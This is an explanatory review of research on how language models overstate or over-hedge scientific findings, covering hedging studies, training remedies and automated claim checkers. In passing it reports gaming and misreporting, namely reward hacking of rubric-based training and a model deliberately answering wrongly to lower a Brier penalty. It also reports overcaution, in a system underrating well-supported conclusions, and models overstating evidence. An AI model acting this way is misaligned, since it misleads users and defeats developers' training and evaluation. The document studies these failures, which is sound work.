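Four PhD students also read Astra's rewrites of 20 paragraphs, half in the polished version and half in the version written for a reviewer. They rated the reviewer version less readable (5.05 against 5.75 on a seven-point scale) and said it took more effort to understand (3.60 against 2.55). They also thought the authors sounded less certain in that version, by about one point out of five. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions.

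Results from four readers are very thin evidence about readers in general. The four were volunteers and specialists, and the two versions differed in more than their caveats. The perfect scores suggest that the questions were too easy to detect confusion. Lower perceived certainty isn't a fault in itself, because some of the original claims were too strong. The rest of the study covers only English computer science papers, with one output per model for each prompt.

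### A narrow claim can be well supported

Caution can also go wrong when a model rates evidence. In *CalBrief* (June 2026), Fu, Kang and Zhao collected 16 sets of related papers on AI and language technology and compiled 96 conclusions from them. People checked these conclusions and labelled 61 as moderately supported and 35 as weakly supported.

Under their labelling rule, a narrow scope does not by itself make a claim weak. A claim gets the higher label if its wording stays within what the researchers tested and the evidence supports it there. It is weak only if the support is partial, indirect or disputed even within that scope. For example, "System A answered more questions correctly than System B on this test" can be well supported even if nobody has tried either system in a hospital, but "System A is better for hospitals" would need evidence from hospitals.

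Likewise, the lack of a five-year trial doesn't weaken the claim that dulaglutide lowered blood sugar over 26 weeks. If a claim already states a limit on its scope, marking it down for that limit counts the problem twice. GRADE's deduction for indirectness is consistent with this, because it applies when someone wants to use the evidence for a different target.

Fu and colleagues built a system that listed gaps in the evidence and then applied fixed rules to rate each conclusion "moderate", "weak", "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". Of the 61 conclusions with moderate support, it rated two correctly and the other 59 too low. It marked down narrow claims for lacking evidence that only a broader claim would need, such as a test in real use. The system was right 3 per cent of the time, while rating everything "moderate" would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

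To find the cause, the researchers gave the same conclusions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash. With only "moderate" and "weak" to choose from, the models averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight. Adding the other two labels lowered the average to 0.22, and this drop accounts for about 63 per cent of the difference between the plain models and the full system. Telling the models about gaps in the evidence had almost no effect beyond that, and the system's fixed rules accounted for 36 per cent.

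Much of the plain models' apparent over-caution when they could answer "uncertain" was an effect of the scoring. The human labels were only ever "moderate" or "weak", so any other answer counted as an error, even for a conclusion with very thin support. When Fu and colleagues counted "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as "weak", much of the loss disappeared. Claude Sonnet's best result was then 0.65, up from 0.56 with two labels, while GPT-4o (0.61 against 0.62) and Gemini Flash (0.51 against 0.55) came close to their two-label scores. The scoring does not explain the full system's over-caution, since even with this change it would still have rated 59 well-supported conclusions as weak.

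The benchmark is small. Two people independently labelled only 12 of the conclusions for strength, though they agreed on all 12. The rule doesn't depend on those numbers.

### Hedging has fallen in machine-learning abstracts

Although models add many caveats, hedging in machine-learning abstracts has declined since ChatGPT's release. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from before and after the release, using 44,946 papers submitted to four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Words such as "may", "could" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8 per cent. At the average length of 177 words, hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed.

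Jang and colleagues think chatbots may be removing cautious wording, but their data can't show that. They didn't record which authors had used a chatbot, and writing styles in the field may have changed for other reasons.

Their result doesn't contradict the study of defensive writing. Most of their papers predate the GPT versions that add many qualifications, and an author who asks only for polishing wouldn't get many. Word counts would also miss many of Astra's qualifications. For example, "These results do not establish general applicability" contains none of the listed hedges, and "establish" is listed as an assertive word.

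### More caution or less

The case for more caution is that a reader can skip a needless caveat in seconds, but can't supply a limit they have never heard of, and may take a drug because that limit was left out. Models often overstate findings, as the tests of their summaries showed, and most of Astra's retractions were justified. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

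That last figure supports hedging less than it seems to. In the same study, hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 where chance is 0.5. Adding "may" to every answer would remove even this small signal.

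Stating an assumption would help more than a needless caveat. When a question left out what it referred to, models that answered anyway had to guess, and they were wrong 52 per cent of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing information. "Assuming you mean type 2 diabetes" takes six words and lets the user correct a wrong guess.

People who want fewer caveats worry, plausibly, that readers will stop paying attention to them. If an adviser attaches five routine warnings to every answer, a parent may skip the sixth, about thyroid cancer in the family. None of these studies tested this, and the four readers of Astra's rewrites missed nothing they were asked about. There is better evidence that indiscriminate hedging harms the answers themselves. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that an instruction to avoid definite claims and use words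 such as "may" cut the performance of a Llama and a Qwen model by about 26 per cent.

Banning caveats can cause other errors. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports. With no special instructions, the model added 59 defensive statements and 2 unsupported facts. Telling it to avoid defensive writing cut the defensive statements to 7 but raised the unsupported facts to 51.

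Chang got better results by having one agent list possible objections and another estimate how likely an ordinary, knowledgeable reader would be to raise each. A third agent saw only the likely objections and wrote the report. This left 2 defensive statements and no unsupported facts, and the reports kept 93 per cent of the drafts' claims, compared with 80 per cent at first. However, an AI model did all the counting, and business reports carry less risk than medical advice. In medicine, the filter would also have to account for the harm that omitting a warning could cause, because few parents would think to ask about a rare thyroid cancer.

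## Training models to limit their extrapolations

Chang's agents corrected a finished model's writing without changing the model, but developers can also train a model to write differently. Which training would help depends on why models overstate. A model that already has good information about how far a claim applies may only need practice expressing it. If it lacks that information, training it to sound careful will make it put caveats in the wrong places.

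### Whether models have the information

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such information in 22 open models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models read 20,611 clinical claims, each graded from high to very low for the strength of its evidence. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a claim, and separately asked the models to state the grade.

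The classifier reached a median AUROC of 71.8, where guessing gives 50 and a perfect classifier 100. AUROC here is the chance, in per cent, that a claim with a particular grade scores higher for that grade than a claim without it, averaged over the four grades. When the models stated a grade, they were right a median of 22 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from picking a grade at random.

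Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they don't express. This only weakly supports the popular idea that a model "knows but does not say", because the signal largely reflected how people word strong and weak claims. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, without a language model, did better than the one that used the models' internal activity (78.9), and combining the two didn't help.

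The classifier also failed to transfer. When trained on claims from two grading systems, it scored 52.0 on a third. On clinical topics left out of its training, its median score was 58.0, with a range from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores came from topics whose claims mostly shared one source, which the classifier could recognise by its style.

The stated grades may also look worse than they are. About 96 per cent of the claims came from a database that automatically scores trials for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh sorted those trials into bands relative to one another, labelled moderate, low and very low. A one-sentence finding rarely reveals how well a trial was run, so the models had little information on which to base a grade. The classifier, unlike the models, had learned from its training data how common each grade was, but it still picked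 the right grade only 47 per cent of the time. Answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5 per cent.

Tests that give the model the evidence are more informative. Zyskind's systems rejected most of their own overstatements in a separate check, so they could compare a claim with its source, but they didn't do so in their ordinary answers. Training could plausibly change that. It is less clear that models can judge whether a finding holds for a target nobody has studied.

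### Whether human ratings reward breadth

Peters and Chin-Yee conjecture that models overgeneralize because human raters like confident and broadly applicable answers. This conjecture depends on three premises involving a *reward model*, a separate model that developers train to predict which of two answers a rater would choose.

1. Raters prefer confident, broad answers to careful ones.
2. A reward model trained on their choices picks up that preference.
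3. A language model trained to please the reward model then writes more confidently and more broadly.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) asserts, without testing it, that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests this might happen because raters short of time may judge answers by superficial features.

Where researchers have compared people with reward models, the reward models look worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as vagueness, length or jargon. The vagueness test used 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. Reward models chose the vague answer more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five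 features, people slightly disfavoured the answer with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured it (+0.36). On this evidence, the first premise is doubtful, and reward models can develop preferences that people don't share.

The link between reward models and confidence is better supported. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. Raters are very unlikely to have taught the models this directly, because the training data seldom contained explicit confidence scores. Leng and colleagues also found that models trained on human preferences stated higher confidence than earlier versions of the same models.

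None of these experiments measured reach. In one of Bharadwaj's examples, the vague answer is that exercise "supports health" and the specific one is that regular exercise "reduces visceral fat". The second is more informative, but both are generic statements that leave out who exercised and for how long. A reward model could learn to prefer specific answers and still favour overgeneralizations.

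Ratings can also favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* examined a dataset of AI-rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. AI reviewers in the study of defensive writing also favored caveats. The effect of ratings may therefore depend on the rater, and a developer who switches from human to AI raters could replace too few caveats with too many.

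Peters and Chin-Yee mention other possible causes. Models may copy the generics that fill the scientific text they learn from. They may also undergo "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new skill disrupts an older one. Another possible cause is the scoring of maths and factual questions, where developers often give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This scoring rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives no credit for admitting doubt.

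Llama 3.3 overgeneralized much more than the Claude models. Scientific text alone can't easily explain the difference, since developers draw on much of the same published research, and neither can human ratings alone, because Anthropic has used them too. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a "research preview", broadened claims less than most of the other new models. They see this as consistent with the idea that the fault arises late in development. But one model is weak evidence, and we can't tell from the label how much training on ratings it had received.

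To test directly which stage of training leads a model to draw broad conclusions, researchers could give the same abstracts to copies of the model saved before and after each stage, and count the broad conclusions at each point. Peters and Chin-Yee compared only finished models, so their results can't show which stage is responsible.

### Written principles

Developers can try remedies before they settle the cause. They can train models on written principles, on pairs of example answers, on scores from a list of criteria, or on scores for stated probabilities. Most experiments with these methods concern trivia, maths or the general quality of answers, and using them to limit extrapolation is still a proposal. The closest test is in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, where Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the results of biology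 experiments from related ones.

In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise its own answers and choose between them. *The Polite Liar* notes that these principles include truthfulness. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people can agree on a value such as honesty and still disagree about what the word means. One rater could accept "dulaglutide is safe for youths with type 2 diabetes" as honest because the FDA approved the drug for patients aged ten and over, while another could reject it because of the thyroid warning.

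A principle about reach would have to specify what to compare. It might read, "Before applying a result to people, doses or periods outside the study, give the reason it should hold there. If the reason is good, make the claim plainly." The last sentence is meant to stop the model from treating every extrapolation as a fault.

Experiments with prompts give some reason to prefer specific instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy backfired with most models, while Singha Roy's instruction to match claims to evidence helped. But a prompt affects one answer, and neither team trained a model on its instructions.

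### Pairs that differ only in reach

Leng and colleagues corrected their reward models with pairs of identical answers that carried different confidence scores. If raters had preferred the answer in the original data, the version with high confidence won. If raters had rejected it, the version with low confidence won. The reward model therefore couldn't do well by always favouring confidence or always favouring doubt. When they used the corrected reward model to train Llama3-8B, its calibration error on school maths problems fell by 6.4 points compared with standard training, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. (Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right.)

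Bharadwaj and colleagues used a less balanced design. They took answers that raters had rejected, had GPT-4o make them vaguer or wordier, and added the new versions to the training data as more rejected answers. This reduced disagreement between reward models and people over vagueness by 22.8 percentage points and left scores on a general test almost unchanged. But it overcorrected for flattery. The reward models had already chosen the flattering answer less often than people did, and the training raised disagreement from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The researchers tested only the corrected reward models, so we don't know how a chatbot trained with them would write.

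Neither team varied reach, but the same approach would suit it. The pairs would need to include some in which the broader sentence is right.

| Evidence given to the model | Preferred sentence | Rejected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The dulaglutide trial | Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide lowered blood sugar more than placebo in patients aged 10 to 17. | Dulaglutide lowers blood sugar in children. |
| Many trials of several statins in varied groups of patients | Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks in a wide range of adults. | One statin reduced heart attacks in the patients studied. |
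| The dulaglutide trial, with a question about an eight-year-old | The trial included nobody under ten. | These results may not apply in every setting. |

*Invented training pairs.*

If all the pairs were like the one in the top row, a model could learn to always prefer the longer or narrower sentence. The statin pair rewards it for making full use of broad evidence, and the bottom pair trains it to prefer a scope limit to an empty caveat. Developers would also need to vary length and style within each kind of pair so that the reward model can't use them as a shortcut.

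A rater can't tell which of the two sentences about statins should be preferred without reading the studies, so such pairs are much more expensive than ordinary ratings.

### Rubrics

In rubric-based training, a model grades each answer against a list of written criteria, and the grade becomes the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) says that developers first used such lists to evaluate models and later to train them. Some developers add negative criteria that penalize known faults.

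A rubric for the father's question about dulaglutide could give credit for telling him that the trial enrolled nobody under ten, and for explaining what would have to be true for the drug to work in his daughter. It could take marks off for calling the drug "safe" without qualification and for any caveat with no basis in the evidence. Such criteria are more precise than a general principle because an expert writes them for a particular question.

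A model trained with a rubric may learn to satisfy the rubric at the expense of the answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its original version when judges used the rubric but lost when they compared the answers without one. On science questions, this happened even when a stronger model applied the rubric during training, and the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of the comparisons made without the rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalized padding, irrelevance and factual errors.

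*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical consultations. Without a rubric, one AI judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and another preferred it in nearly all of them. But the judges disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing. Patients might also judge the consultations differently from the AI judges.

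If a rubric gave a point for every limit an answer mentions, a model trained on it would tell the father about the 46 trial centres, the nine countries and the BMI threshold, as well as his daughter's age. All of these details would be true, but he would have to work out which one matters. Deducting points can also cause problems, because a model trained with deductions like CalBrief's would learn to doubt well-supported findings.

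*Rubric Dropout* proposes grading on random selections of a rubric's criteria, so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. That may make the model slower to game the rubric, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric's writers forgot. A rubric for how answers state a finding's reach would at least need a criterion for whether the answer helps the user decide.

### Scoring stated probabilities

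A developer can also have the model state the probability that a claim is true and then score that probability, for example with the Brier penalty, (q − outcome)², where q is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model's best estimate is that a result in mice has a 0.3 chance of holding in people. If it says 0.3, it expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it says 0.9, it expects 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. In general, when the model's best estimate is p:

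`expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²`

The first part doesn't depend on the stated probability. The second is zero only when the stated probability equals the model's estimate, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. Excessive caution also raises the expected penalty. Stating 0 for the mouse result gives an expected penalty of 0.30. For a claim with a 0.9 chance of being true, stating 0.3 gives 0.45, compared with 0.09 for stating 0.9.

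*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this penalty is used alone, a model can lower it by giving wrong answers on purpose. If the model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right and it states a confidence of 0.3, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence near 0, its penalty is almost 0.

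Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model that reports its confidence honestly then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which is p². In this example, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.09 and the deliberate error earns 0, so the model does better by trying. Doubling the Brier penalty would lower the best answer's expected reward to −0.12, and the deliberate error would again score higher. Tan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that models learn to exploit rewards with this flaw on some questions.

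Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Then they tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Correct answers plus Brier penalty |
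|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration on the other questions worse, which supports the suspicion about right-or-wrong scoring. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar material with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar material a 21-point gap remained, so users still couldn't rely on the stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

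Other schemes let the model decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) penalises wrong answers and treats abstaining as legitimate. In a version that Tan and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent sure. This suits a quiz better than medical advice, because a model with a 0.6 estimate for an eight-year-old would abstain, although a parent and a doctor could use that estimate.

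All these rewards work as intended only if somebody else sets the question. An adviser that chooses its own claims can always make one that is nearly certain to be true. If it said "Dulaglutide may affect blood sugar in some children", it would earn almost the full reward for correctness with almost no Brier penalty, but the father would learn nothing useful. To train an adviser to state a finding's reach, developers would have to fix the claim in advance, including the patients, the dose, the size of the effect and the period.

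### Predicting experiments from related ones

Igoe and colleagues did fix the claims. A typical claim is that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, perhaps on other drugs or other cells, and gives the probability that the claim is true. The researchers have the result of the experiment that tests the claim, but they hide it from the model. Other questions cover which genes cancer cells depend on and which genetic variants are associated with human traits.

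Half the claims were true by design, so always answering 0.5 would give an average penalty of 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not do significantly better, although both ranked true claims above false ones fairly well (AUROC of about 74 and 75 on the scale used above). The probabilities they gave were mostly too low.

Calling this underconfidence may be a little unfair, because the original data weren't evenly balanced and a model that predicts most drugs won't affect most genes could be right outside the test. When the researchers told the models to start from 0.5, their calibration improved modestly but they ranked claims less well.

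Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 96,000 such questions. They could safely use the Brier penalty without a reward for correctness because the model can't change the claim. The model's average calibration error fell to about 0.03. A version that outputs a probability directly, trained with a related penalty, had the best Brier score, 0.177, and an AUROC of 82.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over by training that last version on two of the three fields and testing it on the third. It kept between 26 and 70 per cent of the full model's performance, depending on the field. Its calibration transferred to the new field, but its ability to rank claims did not. They acknowledge that even the good calibration may be partly an effect of the design, because half the claims in each field were true. A model that had learned only this fact would look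 well calibrated in a new field. The result gives little reason to expect that training on cancer cells would produce good probabilities about patients.

Compared with a ranking by experts, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. An adviser needs such evidence to extrapolate from one drug or group of patients to another. Every model also changed its probabilities too much in response to new results. The overreaction was greatest in the untrained Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning, and training almost removed it. But the version with the best Brier score still overreacted by a factor of more than two, so a good average score doesn't guarantee a sensible response to each new study.

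This is the closest thing to a test of training models to judge how far scientific findings apply, but it covers only part of the task. The model read short, structured results instead of papers, and it answered with a number. It didn't have to notice a limit in a methods section or explain to a user why a finding might not apply.

### Outcomes that come late or never

Igoe and colleagues could score their model because the hidden experiments had already been run. The extrapolations that users care about often have no known outcome. Nobody under ten took part in the dulaglutide trial, so its results can't be used to score a prediction about an eight-year-old. Many of the therapies in Ineichen's survey of animal research never reached a human study.

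Developers could instead give a model an old animal study and score its prediction against a later human trial. The model may have read about that trial during training, and would then be recalling the answer. Trials that finished after its training data ended would avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them.

Selection is harder to avoid, because companies mostly take promising therapies into human trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 therapies reach a trial and 20 of them work, and that 6 of the other 60 would also have worked. A model scored only on the trials would learn to predict a 0.5 chance of success in humans from a new animal result, when the right figure is 0.26. The Brier penalty would teach the model to overstate even while working as intended. Developers would have to estimate how the untested therapies would have done, or restrict the model's predictions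 to therapies that are about to enter a trial.

A reward that ignores outcomes and only penalizes claims that go beyond the evidence gives a model no reason to make justified extrapolations. The model can avoid every penalty by confining each finding to "the participants in this study" or by adding a caveat to every sentence. It would then fail the fifteen-year-old for whom the trial is good evidence.

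Where no outcome exists, developers could instead train the model on pairs of answers judged by experts, who would read the studies and decide whether the reasons for extending a result to younger children are good enough. The model would learn to agree with the experts, so if they were wrong about how young children respond to the drug, the model would learn their mistake.

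## Checking whether a model's claims stay within their evidence

Whichever way developers train an adviser, somebody has to be able to tell whether its claims fit the evidence. Testers who assess a finished adviser face the same task. They can do it in five steps:

1. Extract each claim from the answer and write it as a sentence that could be true or false by itself.
2. Note the people, treatment, comparison, outcome, setting and time that the claim covers. Where the claim leaves one of these out, note how a layperson would probably read it.
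3. Do the same for the study, working from the full paper.
4. Compare the two and mark every point where the claim is wider or narrower than the study.
5. Wherever the claim is wider, look for a *bridge*, a stated reason to expect the finding to hold there, and check whether any evidence supports it.

Suppose an AI adviser tells the father of the eight-year-old with type 2 diabetes: "In a trial, dulaglutide lowered blood sugar in young people over 26 weeks. It should do the same for your daughter, because it works the same way at her age. It will also help her lose weight."

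| Claim | Difference from the trial | Bridge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide lowered blood sugar in young people over 26 weeks | Gives no ages, dose or comparison | Not needed, as the claim only reports the trial | Accurate |
| It should lower the daughter's blood sugar | She is eight, and the patients were 10 to 17 | "It works the same way at her age", with no evidence | Too wide unless evidence supports the bridge |
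| It will help her lose weight | She is eight, and the drug did not affect BMI in the trial | None | Too wide |

If another study showed that the drug works the same way in younger children, the second claim could pass, even though it goes beyond the trial. A checker that compared claims only with the trial would reject it with or without that study.

Besides making two claims that are too wide, the answer omits two limits that are decisive for this father. It leaves out that the trial included nobody under ten, and it leaves out the warning about thyroid cancer in the family. The table can't show these omissions because it covers only the claims the answer makes. To catch them, testers need to list the limits that matter to this user's decision before they see any answers.

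### Why one score isn't enough

An answer can also be too narrow, for instance if it limits the finding to the trial's own patients. Testers should separately count claims that are too wide, claims that are too narrow, and omissions of decisive limits. Here are invented results for three advisers that each answered 100 questions, with at most one fault per answer.

| Adviser | Too wide | Too narrow | Decisive limit omitted | Answers without a fault |
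|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | 4 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 24 | 4 | 70 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 24 | 70 |

Models A, B and C all score 70 per cent. But A recommends treatments to people they may not help, B discourages people from treatments that would probably help them, and C makes few false claims but leaves out warnings. A developer who saw only the score wouldn't know which fault to fix, and more caution would make B worse.

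A single scale from "too cautious" to "too bold" is even more misleading, because opposite faults cancel out. An adviser that made 15 claims that were too wide and 15 that were too narrow could get the same average as one with no faults. Measuring only overstatement rewards excessive caution. The system that Fu and colleagues built made no unsupported inferences by their measure, but it underrated nearly every well-supported conclusion.

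### Scoring 10,641 claims with eight models

Reading every paper in full is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison of claims with evidence. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers submitted to two leading conferences. They had eight models find the passages, tables and figures in the rest of each paper that supported each claim. The models then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

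Each model scored a claim once from the paper alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews added. Reviewers often point out missing experiments or unjustified generalizations that a model might miss on its own. Adding the reviews raised scores by only 0.028 on average. Low scores mostly rose and high ones mostly fell, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But if scores are partly random, a claim with a very high or low first score will tend to get a less extreme second one, even when the review adds nothing.

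To check the scores, two experts in computer science rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Agreement between the models and the experts, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.62. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the disagreement was 38 per cent of what chance would produce. James and colleagues call 0.62 substantial agreement, but Krippendorff recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. With only 30 claims, the margin of error is also wide. The researchers don't report how well the two experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how much better the models could have done.

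James and colleagues then trained three smaller models on the scores and tested them on claims from other papers.

| Model | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on text and figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

*Agreement with the reference scores, where 1 means identical scores. The measure penalizes scores that are consistently too high or too low.*

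The trained Qwen model did better than the best untrained models, GPT-5-mini and the much larger Ovis2-34B, which both reached 0.49. But the reference scores were averages of the eight models' own scores, so the test shows that a small model can learn to imitate the panel. The only evidence that the panel is right comes from the 30 claims the experts rated. Removing any one model from the panel changed the averages very little, but this check can't reveal a mistake all eight share.

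The method also has gaps that affect how well it judges reach. The instructions asked the models for sentences that support a claim, so the models could easily leave out a sentence that limits it. The scale stops at "well stated", so a claim far narrower than its evidence gets the same 0 as an accurate one. The instructions also describe overclaiming as exaggerated language, which mixes tone with reach. In one example, the researchers reworded a claim about how a model represents text. A version with "formally prove" scored 0.85 and one with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The second version also claimed less, so the difference in scores could have come from the claim or from its tone.

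James and colleagues sensibly recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely at a paper, not as grounds for rejecting it.

### An automated judge that failed

In their study of defensive writing, Liao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash check 482 claims from papers against sheets listing each paper's methods and results. The model labelled each claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, an interpretation, or not covered by the evidence. Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims from the same sheets, without seeing the model's labels.

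Both students agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims, so the task wasn't entirely subjective. They had also seen exactly the same material as the judge, so missing information can't explain why they disagreed with it.

Relying on the judge's labels would have made GPT-6 Astra look much worse. The judge labelled 30 per cent of the claims that Astra retracted when it anticipated a reviewer's concerns as supported, and only 7 per cent as overstated or contradicted. Two other students, who read the full papers, had considered most of Astra's retractions warranted. Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the judge's labels.

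The same model had been very good at spotting planted caveats, so testers can't assume a judge that passes one check will pass another. A high overall agreement rate can also hide this kind of failure. The judge called only 5 per cent of the 482 claims overstated or contradicted, so even if all those labels were wrong, it could still have agreed with people on 95 per cent of the claims. Testers who want to rely on a judge's warnings should have people check a large sample of the claims it flags.

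### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker gives many false alarms when overstated claims are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are overstated, and the checker catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. It flags 80 overstated claims and 90 sound ones, so only 47 per cent of its flags are right.

| Overstated claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
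|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, so a larger share of its flags are wrong when the adviser overstates fewer claims. If 100 claims in 1,000 are overstated, testers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent for nine out of ten flags to be right. In the middle row, a developer who penalised flagged claims in training would punish more sound claims than overstated ones, which would push the model towards needless caution.

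The checker can still save work. In the middle row, a person who reads only the 170 flagged claims, instead of all 1,000, will find 80 of the 100 overstated ones. A second automated checker could shorten the list further. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, it would keep 64 of the 80 correct flags and only 9 of the 90 false ones. If it misread papers in the same way as the first, it would remove far fewer of the false flags.

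Testers can also estimate how many claims are overstated without knowing which flags are right, provided they know the checker's error rates:

`share overstated = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)`

In the example, that is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 0.10. Reporting the raw figure of 17 per cent would make the adviser look considerably worse than it is. Raw figures also understate improvement. If the adviser halved its overstated claims from 100 to 50, flags would fall only from 170 to 135. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar answers, since a checker tested on machine-learning papers may miss far more overstated claims in medicine.

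### Health benchmarks and uncertainty

HealthBench, a public test from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to measure this kind of judgment in health advice. Physicians wrote criteria for realistic conversations, and a model grades each answer against them. One of the test's seven themes, responding under uncertainty, covers whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately when the patient's situation is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

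OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores, as corrected in September 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 60.5 | 64.7 |

*Scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of answers.*

OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for the uncertainty theme, so the improvement could come from better emergency referrals or clearer explanations, with no change in how Astra handles weak evidence. OpenAI also believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends the Professional version for the strongest models.

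Without an adjustment for length, an adviser could raise its score by listing every limit of a study. On HealthBench, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points. This discourages padding, but the deduction is the same for a decisive warning as for a useless one of the same length.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. If two physicians had each marked criteria as met at random, at the actual rate of 77 per cent, they would have disagreed 35 per cent of the time. Disagreement was lowest for the uncertainty theme, at 19.2 per cent, and highest for whether the model should have asked for more information, at 30 per cent.

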